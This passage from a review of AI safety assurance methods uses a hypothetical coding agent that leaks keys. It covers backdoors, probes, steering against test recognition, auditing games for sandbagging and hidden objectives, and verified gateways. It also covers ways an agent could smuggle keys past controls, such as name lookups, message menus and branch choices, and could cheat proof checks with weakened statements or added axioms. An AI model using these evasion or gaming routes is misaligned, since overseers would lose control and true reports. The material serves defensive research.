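The survey's most promising open direction combines mechanistic calculation with sampling. An entrant can calculate the mean of some middle-layer activations analytically, sample the network as usual, and use the gap between the sampled and calculated means to correct the final answer. One team more than doubled its sampling efficiency this way. The correction is only as accurate as the calculated means, so better mechanistic methods would help even if they never replaced sampling.

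For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, and this worked. *Everything we tried* (504aldo) describes a one-person entry, with all its code written by Anthropic's Claude, that was tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard in September. The published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the contest's budget. The entry compressed the third-order cumulants enough to use a quarter of the budget, and scored about 200 times better than sampling. Setting the third-order cumulants of single units to zero in the last layer alone made the error ten times larger.

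Submissions closed on 17 October. These figures come from the public leaderboard, but AIcrowd planned to decide the prizes by a rerun on networks that nobody had seen. The entry contains a few constants fitted to eight sample networks. Fitting them this way is reasonable when all the networks come from the same random process, but a company with one trained agent has no such collection of networks to use.

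The contest suggests that the ratio of depth to width matters more than depth alone, and Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with this ratio. The ratio was 1 to 8 in the first phase and 1 to 64 in the second. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a ratio of 1 to 128. If the conjecture carried over to language models, the main problem would probably be their weights, inputs and repeated passes rather than their shape.

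### From random networks to a coding agent

Training selects weights that work together, so treating them as random numbers no longer gives good estimates. The group plans to start with random networks and adapt its methods to each step of training, treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part. The trained case it has described in most detail is a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer are trained. The group does not expect cumulant propagation to work even in this case, because with badly chosen weights, the high-order cumulants that the method drops can be the largest.

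An agent also applies the same weights thousands of times, once for each token. The closest problem on the group's list is the *recurrent* network, which feeds its output back into itself. The group expects recurrent networks to be much harder than ordinary ones, even with random weights, because reusing weights can create structure that would almost never arise otherwise. The group also lists random transformers as an open problem.

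The algorithm also starts from a formula for the input distribution, but the coding company has only logs of real sessions. Wu and colleagues name this as a key challenge. The company could train a language model to generate realistic sessions and use that model as the formula. The estimate would then apply to the generated sessions, which would probably lack any kind of session missing from the logs.

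Finally, someone has to define the event in a form that the algorithm can analyse. The group imagines a catastrophe detector made of several language models that work together to investigate each output. The algorithm would have to analyse the detector as well as the agent, and a more capable agent might learn to produce harmful outputs that the detector misses. *Competing with sampling* mostly sets this problem aside. With a simpler detector, such as a text search for keys, even an accurate estimate of how often it flags outputs could be far below the true leak rate.

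### Weights that hide what they do

Even a perfect method of analysis might fail if it has only the finished weights. For example, no efficient tester can find the white-box backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues constructed. Someone studying a network with such a backdoor would find a good explanation of its ordinary behaviour and no sign that anything was missing. The Alignment Research Center has studied a formal version of this problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

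Weights can also be misleading without any hidden mechanism. If a developer generates a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest failure rate, that network's weights may contain no compact explanation for the failures, because they result from the selection. Someone who watched the search would know that the network fails unusually often, but could not give a short proof of this to someone who had not.

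The group proposes to address this by building the explanation during training. In this version of the matching sampling principle, a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation. E runs alongside T, takes about as long, and records structure as training creates it. The cost of producing a model would roughly double, which the Alignment Research Center considers worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

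The estimating algorithm would have to use the explanation without checking it. The group considered requiring explanations that the algorithm could check, but this would multiply the permitted running time by the number of weights. The group argues that checking is unnecessary because the guarantee already covers whatever E produces, on average over random seeds.

That average assumes that the seed is random. In the white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer tampers with the random numbers, so the seed is not random. An explaining algorithm that started from those numbers would miss the tampering, which had already happened. The algorithm would have to observe how the trainer chose the numbers, or the numbers would have to come from a source the trainer does not control.

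A company that trains its own agent could arrange this. A company that buys its agent would have to rely on the supplier's explanation or have someone it trusts watch the training run. If the model has already been trained, the developer would have to replay the training from complete records, if it kept them.

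## Searching the internals for hidden behaviour

Nobody can fully explain how a frontier model works, so evaluators search its activations for specific signs of trouble. For example, they might look for signs that a coding agent is about to send a key to an outside system, or that it represents its session as a test. Such a search can find behaviour that thousands of test sessions miss. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may be present but undetected.

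### Probes

The simplest tool is a *linear probe*. At each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of activations, typically thousands of numbers. A probe multiplies each activation h by a fixed weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

If the score exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. The coding company could build one as follows.

1. Collect sessions in which the agent sends a dummy key outside, and similar sessions in which it sends a harmless string.
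2. Record the activations of one layer just before the agent sends anything.
3. Choose weights that separate the two groups. A simple choice is the average activations before a leak minus the average before a harmless message.
4. Set the threshold using new sessions. A lower threshold catches more leaks but raises more false alarms.

A probe takes little extra computation, because the model calculates the activations anyway. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. In 2024 Anthropic reported that probes could detect when models with planted backdoors were about to behave dangerously, after the models had appeared safe in training.

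A probe's weakness is that it learns whatever separates its training examples. If most of the company's leak sessions involve configuration files and few of the harmless ones do, the probe may detect configuration files rather than leaks. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of a workshop series on trustworthy language processing, describes a similar case. Sahoo and colleagues found that probes that accurately distinguished types of reasoning were detecting the format of the tasks.

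### Sparse autoencoders and their successors

A *sparse autoencoder* can reveal something nobody thought to look for because, unlike a probe, it needs no examples of the behaviour.

Language models represent many more concepts than a layer has activations, so each activation plays a part in many concepts and means little alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the whole list of activations h as a sum of features from a long dictionary:

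h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_n v_n

Each v is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of that feature at the current token. Training minimises

(squared error of the sum) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

The second term penalises strong features, so nearly all the strengths are zero at any token. The crosscoder in the previous section does the same for several layers at once. Evaluators, or language models they use, then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and label the feature, for example as "criticism of government".

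A feature's label can be wrong. The sum of the features also never reproduces the activations exactly, so the behaviour may depend on what the features leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite three studies as evidence that explanations of a model's internals can look plausible but be incomplete or false.

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a free-form description of an activation, which Anthropic describes as translating Claude's thoughts into text. The *Jacobian lens* translates the activations in a middle layer into words, using the average effect of small changes in those activations. A version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, discards groups of activations with poor readouts and more reliably reveals the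 intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. These tools are easier to use than a list of features, but a fluent description can still be wrong.

### Steering against test recognition

*Steering* changes the activations instead of reading them. To find out whether an agent behaves well only because it recognises tests, an evaluator can record its activations on prompts from real use and on prompts from tests, subtract the averages, and add the difference back during a test:

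v = average(real use) − average(tests)

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. If v captures test recognition, the agent now processes a test as if it were real use.

Suppose the company's agent leaks no keys in 30,000 ordinary tests but leaks 60 in 30,000 tests with steering. Any large change to the activations can disturb a model, so the company does a third run, adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, and sees no leaks. Together, the three results would be strong evidence that test recognition had been hiding leaks.

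A clean result with steering is weaker evidence. It gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 for the steered agent, which is not the agent the company deploys. The vector may also have removed only part of the recognition. The company could check this with the sorting test described earlier, if the agent answers honestly.

Hua and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, shows that steering can work on a model trained to behave differently in tests. Nanda (2025) writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering was more effective than complex methods in Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of tests.

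### Audits with a planted behaviour

Researchers test these tools with *auditing games*, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who do not know what it is to find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an influential auditing game in March 2025. They trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its replies during training. Four teams investigated, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data both contributed to the success, so the result does not show how much interpretability added. The game also included no honest models, so it did not test whether the teams would wrongly accuse one.

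The sandbagging game described earlier did include honest models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave the auditors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes for deception. They flagged all three honest models and only one of the two sandbaggers, so they classified one model of the five correctly. The probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but they also responded to the honest models' odd habits. In the second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

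Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few to estimate hit or false-alarm rates. The red team was also trying to fool the auditors, so hidden behaviour that arises by accident could be easier to find.

AuditBench is much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a bias against AI regulation. They trained four models with each behaviour, 56 in all, and taught them all not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

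The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best tools were black-box tools in which a second model wrote varied prompts. The most successful of these had the target continue raw text outside the chat format, and raised the auditor's success rate to 58.0%. White-box tools helped with only one of the four versions.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success with white-box tools |
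| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents describing it | Imitating good answers | Up 6.7 points |
| Demonstrations of it | Imitating good answers | Almost none |
| Documents describing it | Also penalising confessions | Down 3.5 points |
| Demonstrations of it | Also penalising confessions | Down 3.8 points |

Tools can lower the success rate by sending the auditor after false leads. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often falsely reported being misaligned, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22.3%. In other cases, the auditor misread useful evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of competition problems, but the auditor asked generic questions about coding and usually missed the cheating.

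All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so these success rates don't measure false alarms. An auditor that always makes ten guesses would also make ten about a model with no hidden behaviour.

### Planted behaviour may be easier to find

The usefulness of these hit rates depends on whether planted behaviour resembles real hidden behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, including a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time on average. The rate was 11% when the researchers instead mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's ordinary training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, and 16% when a model learned the quirk by imitating the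 outputs of another model that had it.

The best results also relied on comparing the model with a copy from before the quirk was added. The coding company could do this if it fine-tuned its agent from a model it still has. If the flaw was already in the original model, the company would have no copy without the flaw to compare against.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected odd replies to mostly real user prompts and found causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 replies.

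The researchers then showed another model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. None of the tools tested (sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders) improved its predictions. The tools usually showed both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

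Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with auditing games to where the clues come from. A planted quirk tends to add something to the activations that is absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, so the auditor can look for whatever does not belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already. This would be true of the coding agent's October leaks. A tool might report "configuration file" and "bug report", which anyone reading the session could see, without showing that the first leads to the second.

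These experiments did not involve models that were hiding something. A model with a concealed goal might have telltale activations like those of a planted quirk, and if so, the auditing games would be the better guide. Nobody has a collection of models with real concealed goals to check this against.

### White-box findings in system cards

Anthropic now includes white-box results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. One set of results, from November 2026, covers whether Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised that it was being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports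 that 43% of the transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

At face value, this means test recognition affected the model's choices in more than 40% of the audits. According to the post, however, the card gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. The October replays suggest that recognising a test could make a model's behaviour look either better or worse.

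The 43% also depends on the judge's error rates, which are hard to measure. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in system cards, developers use interpretability tools on questions with no known right answer, such as whether a model silently recognised a test, and mostly hedge the results. If the judge had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, a reading of 43% would correspond to a true share of 38%. With the same hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 40%, the true share would be about 8%.

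Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's overall assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing behavioural evidence from incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### What a clean search proves

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a hidden tendency to leak keys. It searches the agent using a method that finds 80% of planted behaviours and never flags an honest agent, and the search finds nothing.

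Out of 1,000 agents like this one, 100 would have the tendency, and the method would miss 20 of them. It would also clear all 900 honest agents. Among the 920 cleared agents, 20 have the tendency, so the company's suspicion falls from 10% to 2.2%. In general, with a prior suspicion π, a hit rate s and a false-alarm rate f,

suspicion after a clean search = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

The hit rate in this formula is the rate for *real* hidden behaviour, but the company has measured only the rate for planted behaviour.

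| Hit rate on real hidden behaviour | Suspicion after a clean search, no false alarms | Suspicion if the method also flags 30% of honest agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 11.3% |
| 0% | 10% | 13.7% |

If the hit rate fell by as much as it did when Szablewski and colleagues mixed the quirk into ordinary training, it would drop from 80% to about 21%, and the clean search would reduce the company's suspicion by less than a fifth. For a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect, the hit rate is essentially zero. In the last two rows of the right-hand column, the clean search raises the company's suspicion because the method flags honest agents more often than dishonest ones, as happened in the first phase of the sandbagging game.

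A second method helps only if it catches hidden behaviours that the first one misses. If each method finds 80% of them and their misses are independent, two clean searches reduce the probability that the model has a hidden behaviour to 0.4%, but it stays at 2.2%, the figure after one clean search, if both methods miss the same behaviours. This overlap may well occur when tools read the same activations.

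The 2.2% is an estimated probability of a hidden tendency, not a bound on the leak rate. It depends on the starting figure of 10%, which was a guess, and someone who started at 50% would end at 17%. An honest agent can also leak keys by mistake, and a search for deception could miss that.

Even if the company accepts the 2.2% figure, that chance is far too high for its target of at most one expected leak a year. Suppose an agent with the tendency behaves well in tests but leaks in 1 in 1,000 real sessions, or 10,000 times a year. A 2.2% chance of having such an agent means about 220 expected leaks a year. To meet the target, the search would have to reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000, which takes a hit rate of about 99.91%. By the rule of three, the company could show such a hit rate only by testing the search on about 3,300 independent planted behaviours and finding them all. AuditBench has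 14 behaviours. A method that found all 14 would show, at 95% confidence, only that its hit rate is at least 81% for behaviours of the same kind.

A probe can help estimate the leak rate if its error rates are known. In the formula from Srivastava given earlier, the number of samples needed grows quickly as the probe gets less accurate. A probe that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of input requires 16 times as many samples as one that is right 90% of the time. But using the formula again requires knowing the probe's error rates on real triggers.

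### The dispute over interpretability as assurance

Some researchers expect a model's internals to provide evidence that its behaviour cannot. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people are right to be alarmed that nobody understands how these systems work, and that researchers might understand them before they become overwhelmingly powerful. The main argument is that a deceptive model can produce whatever outputs its evaluators want to see, but could much less easily fake the computation behind them. Companies also train models heavily to produce outputs that seem friendly, but put less pressure on their activations, which may therefore be a more faithful guide.

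Szablewski and colleagues' experiments offer some support for this view. The activation oracles that identified quirks 41% of the time used prompts unrelated to the quirk, while a language model that read ordinary outputs on unrelated prompts found almost nothing in most of the same models. An evaluator with white-box access may therefore find signs of a trigger without ever encountering it, which random testing cannot do.

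The main alternative to searching a model's internals is reading its written reasoning, which may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, evaluators will need to read activations to see it.

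Nanda used to accept the argument that interpretability was a path to highly reliable safeguards, but now rejects it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that its supporters rightly point out the flaws in black-box methods but do not hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools have errors of their own. Researchers may find evidence of deception, but if they find none, they cannot know whether they missed it, even if the model is not trying to hide anything. He asks how much of the model they would need to understand, and whether 99.99% would be enough.

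One reply to his post suggests running only the part of the model that researchers understand and discarding the rest. If the understood part were good enough to be useful, nobody would need to know what the rest does. Another commenter objects that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that they address. The compact proofs in the previous section have the same problem.

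Nanda does not think black-box methods are any more reliable than interpretability against a superintelligent system. He still considers interpretability worth investing in, and would combine it with other imperfect methods, partly because its mistakes may differ from theirs. His forecast is about human research under current approaches, and he says he cannot predict what large numbers of advanced AI systems doing research might achieve.

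The two sides therefore agree that evaluators should search the internals, but disagree about whether a search that finds nothing could ever justify high confidence. The evidence so far better supports Nanda's view, because nobody has shown a high detection rate across different training methods, even for planted behaviour.

The research teams have also changed their aims. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted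 behaviour. Anthropic's recent incidents have increased demand for such investigations. This work can succeed at finding and explaining problems without proving that a model has none.

The presence of a problem is easier to confirm than its absence, because evaluators can test a suspicion by experiment. One AuditBench model was biased against AI regulation, and the auditor identified this in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary conversation. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features about regulation and criticism of government, questioned the model about AI policy, and identified the bias in 8 of 16 attempts. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the black-box tools to 15. Similarly, if a readout led the coding company to suspect a new type of configuration file, the company could sample sessions with such files separately, as it would after a stress test. The resulting bound would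 hold even if the readout was wrong.

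## Enforcing limits around the model with verified software

A language model only produces text, which has no effect until ordinary software acts on it by running a command, opening a connection or saving a file. That software is far smaller than the model, and people wrote it to follow rules they can state exactly. The coding company can therefore prove properties of the software that controls what its agent's outputs can do, without proving anything about the agent's network.

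Such a proof supports an enforcement claim, which holds even if the model has a trigger that no test contained, has a backdoor that nobody can detect, or behaves well only in tests. But the company has to specify exactly what the software must prevent, and all of the proof's assumptions have to be true.

### Permission checks and isolation

Suppose the agent runs on an isolated machine whose only route out is a gateway. The company gives the gateway a list A of permitted hosts, and the gateway applies one rule to every message m:

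forward(m) = send m if its destination is in A, otherwise discard m

The specification is that the gateway never contacts a host outside A, whatever messages it receives. The proof is by induction on the number of messages.

1. Before the first message, the gateway has contacted nobody, so the property holds.
2. If the property holds after k messages, the gateway either sends the next one to a host in A or discards it, so the property holds after k + 1.

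Nothing in this argument depends on what the messages contain, which is why two lines can cover all 10^5000 outputs of 1,000 tokens.

A real gateway needs a longer proof because it has to extract the destination from raw bytes, translate host names into numerical addresses and keep thousands of connections apart. The argument also depends on the agent having no other route to the network, so the operating system has to isolate the agent's programs from the gateway's. seL4, the small core of an operating system, has a machine-checked proof, but this kind of assurance used to take a lot of work. According to a retrospective cited in *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026), the project's engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of code.

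Permission checks can control other actions in the same way. OpenAI's Operator agent could not have made its unconfirmed purchase if the payment software had required a confirmation that only the user's device could produce. The check must not rely on anything the agent can write, such as a note in its log that the user agreed.

The gateway proof rules out connections to unlisted hosts, but the agent could still hide a key in text it sends to a permitted host. In October, public bug reports exposed the keys. If the agent needs the site hosting those reports for its work, the site is on the list, and even a perfectly verified gateway would have forwarded every key.

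A specification that covers connections but not name lookups can leave another gap. Before a computer connects to a host, it looks up the host's address through a name server. An agent could look up a host whose name contains the key, and the lookup may reach a server that an attacker runs. The gateway would then refuse the connection, but the attacker could already have the key.

The company could narrow the channel by letting the agent send only messages from a menu of 1,000 approved ones. Each choice carries about 10 bits, so 20 messages can reveal up to about 200 bits of a 256-bit key, leaving about 2^56 possibilities. If an attacker can test guesses, a thousand machines each trying a billion a second could try them all in less than a day. A limit of ten messages per session leaves more than 150 bits unknown, but the agent could send a different part of the key in each of three sessions.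 The timing of the messages can also carry information.

### Tracking where data may go

The software can track where a message's contents came from instead of examining the contents themselves. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues built such a system, CaMeL, to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions for the agent in a web page or file that the agent will read.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes the steps.

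1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It does not read untrusted data.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes all the calls to tools.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools, and stores the answer as a variable.
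4. The interpreter tags every variable with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the company's policy and refuses any call that breaks it.

Tags have to survive calculation. If the plan computes c from a and b, the usual rule is

sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

So c has every source that a or b has, and only people who may read both a and b may read c. Suppose a configuration file has the tag "employees only". The plan reads a key from the file, reverses it, splits it in two and adds the halves to a bug report. Each piece inherits the tag, so the interpreter does not let the plan post the report publicly. This would also have stopped the October leaks, even if nobody had known about the new file type, as long as the company had tagged all its internal files as private by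 default.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted injections, and completed about as many tasks as other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the same separation to several agents that pass data to each other. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, so a program can check a plan before running it. For the coding agent, one such statement might be that a plan never posts to a public site after reading a private file.

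A coding agent is an awkward fit for this design. It often has to read several files before it can choose its next step, whereas CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan without access to them. The command line is a bigger problem. A single command can read any file on the machine, and the interpreter cannot track which parts of those files ended up in the output, so it has to give the output the strictest tag of anything the command could have read. After a few commands everything is tagged private, and the agent can't even post a harmless bug report. Someone then has to approve each release of data by hand, and the proof does not cover these exceptions.

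A plan can also leak information through its choice of actions. Suppose it opens one web page if the first bit of the key is 1 and another if it is 0. Neither request contains anything computed from the key, but 256 such choices, one for each bit, reveal the whole key. The interpreter can prevent this by giving everything inside a branch the tags of the condition, but it will then refuse even more actions that are harmless.

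### Keeping the keys away from the agent

A simpler option is never to give the agent a key. The company could give its keys to a *broker*, a separate program that queries the database at the agent's request. The broker adds the key, sends the query and returns only the result.

The property to prove is *noninterference*. For every sequence of requests r from the agent, and any two keys k and k′ that the database would accept,

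view(k, r) = view(k′, r)

where view(k, r) is everything the agent sees when the key is k. If the equation holds, the agent's behaviour cannot depend on which key the broker has. The agent can then send a randomly chosen 256-bit key only by guessing it, with a probability of about 10^−77 per guess. A session with a billion guesses would have a 10^−68 chance of success, and no sampling is needed to establish this.

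The equation fails if the database repeats the key in an error message, so the proof has to cover what the broker does with every possible reply. The proof also covers only keys that the broker holds. Programmers leave other keys in ordinary files, so the company would have to search each file for keys before copying it to the agent's machine. Searching the inputs is easier than searching the outputs, because the people who wrote the files were mostly not trying to hide anything. But if the new type of configuration file stores its keys in compressed form, the search could miss them, and the agent would then have access to keys that the proof doesn't cover.

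### Accepting an output only with a proof

The agent mainly produces code, which leaves the sandbox when engineers deploy it. Months later, a program the agent wrote could print a live key to a public log. The broker does not prevent this, because deployed programs need real keys to work.

The company could refuse to accept code without a machine-checked proof that it is safe. Such proofs can be checked with software called a *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq. A person writes the statement to be proved, the agent writes the code and the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Langley says that once the statement is correct, only the proof's existence matters. Engineers don't have to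 read the proof or trust the model that wrote it.

An agent could still cheat by weakening the statement it has to prove. It could also add an *axiom*, a statement that Lean's kernel accepts without proof, as the Ethereum Foundation explains in its review of a verified system called SP1. The agent could prove anything from a false axiom. The company's build software therefore has to check that the statement is the approved one and that the proof uses only approved axioms.

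People have to read the statement, which can take real work. The cryptography company Succinct had Claude formalise results from a research paper. According to Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a full cryptographic protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the paper by hand.

For a small script, the statement might be that the script makes no network connections. For a larger program that has to use a key, the statement would again be noninterference, with exceptions for the services that must receive the key. A program without a proof may still be safe, so the rule also makes the company reject some good code. How much it rejects depends mainly on how easily the agent can write proofs.

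### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, worked together on the largest test of this so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes.

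Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that feeds an input to some part of a library. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into statements about every input instead of a sample. For 239 entry points, Claude proved that

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion

A program can have more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs of a single size, which is too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. Claude wrote proofs that code run from 239 fuzz-test entry points doesn't crash, and Rocq's kernel checked them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts their length at 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each entry point. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic notes that formal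 verification has historically required years of expert effort.

Proof has the clearest advantage over random testing when a bug has a narrow trigger. Suppose a library crashes only when eight particular bytes of the input have one exact value. A random input has a 1 in 2^64 chance of matching, so a tester running a billion inputs a second would wait almost 600 years on average. Fuzzing tools do much better than this when they track which parts of the program each input reaches, but they still miss bugs. Claude found some in these libraries that had gone undetected for years. A correct proof rules out such a bug, because the proof can't be completed until someone fixes the bug.

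The proofs apply under narrow conditions. They cover machine code for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set, and model each program as running in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard library. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for entry points that it could not prove, so the 239 do not show how often an attempt succeeds.

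Leip's team is trying to close that gap for x86, where the work is harder. The function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions with four jumps in the RISC-V version, but 316 instructions with 45 jumps in the x86 version the team had to analyse. About six weeks after starting, the team published what it believes is the first machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of such a program on x86 Linux. The proof assumes one specific processor, a single thread, and no interference from outside the program.

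The coding company would benefit most from verifying its gateway. If the code that reads messages has a memory error, a specially crafted message could take control of the gateway and bypass the list of permitted hosts. A no-crash proof like Anthropic's would rule out that attack on the entry points it covers. It would not show that the gateway obeys its list, since a program can send messages to the wrong host without crashing.

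### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this approach from what software does to what an AI system causes in the world. Their proposal has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
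- a *verifier*, which produces a guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model

The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers all inputs. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, an estimate of such a bound can be used, as long as it converges with more computation. The guarantee applies to the whole system, including the hardware and software around the AI, so the system could include a verified gateway.

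The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and should, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen. For example, the company can assume that every permitted website publishes everything it receives, so it does not need to predict what each site will do with a message. If the agent leaks no keys under that assumption, it leaks none in reality.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for several possible world models, each with a probability. Suppose the company proves that no key can leak if its world model is right, but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model omits a route out. If an agent with such a route would leak in 1 in 10,000 sessions, the overall rate is

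0.001 × 0.0001 = 10^−7

which is exactly the company's limit. In practice the company would have a 99.9% chance of no leaks at all and a 0.1% chance of about 1,000 a year. The 1 in 1,000 is a judgement about the company's own knowledge, and the proof does nothing to support it.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue for the proposal largely by arguing against relying on tests. They expect powerful AI to create new situations itself, so that deployment stops resembling the tests. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their call for theory more than it supports proof, because engineers estimate a bridge's strength and add a safety margin, and they have learned a great deal from collapses.

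Since 2024 the verifier has advanced much further than the world model and the specification. The Anthropic and Theorem result contains all three on a small scale. Its world model describes a RISC-V processor running Linux, its specification is "no crash", and its verifier is Rocq. People can write such a model from the processor's published manual. No similar manual exists for a company's employees or a hospital's patients, and making proofs easier to produce does not help people model them.

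### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows that software meets its specification, but people can specify the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a popular example from September 2026. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude formalise part of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome this as a way to find bugs but say it does not yet show that the code is correct. Now that proofs are easier to produce, they think the main difficulty is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

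A theorem about a compression library shows how much a specification can leave out. In a presentation about the language, Lean (2026) gives a theorem that amounts to

decompress(compress(data)) = data

for all data up to a chosen size. This is exactly what users want from a compression program. But it concerns only compressed files that the library itself made, and an attacker would send a file that no honest program produced.

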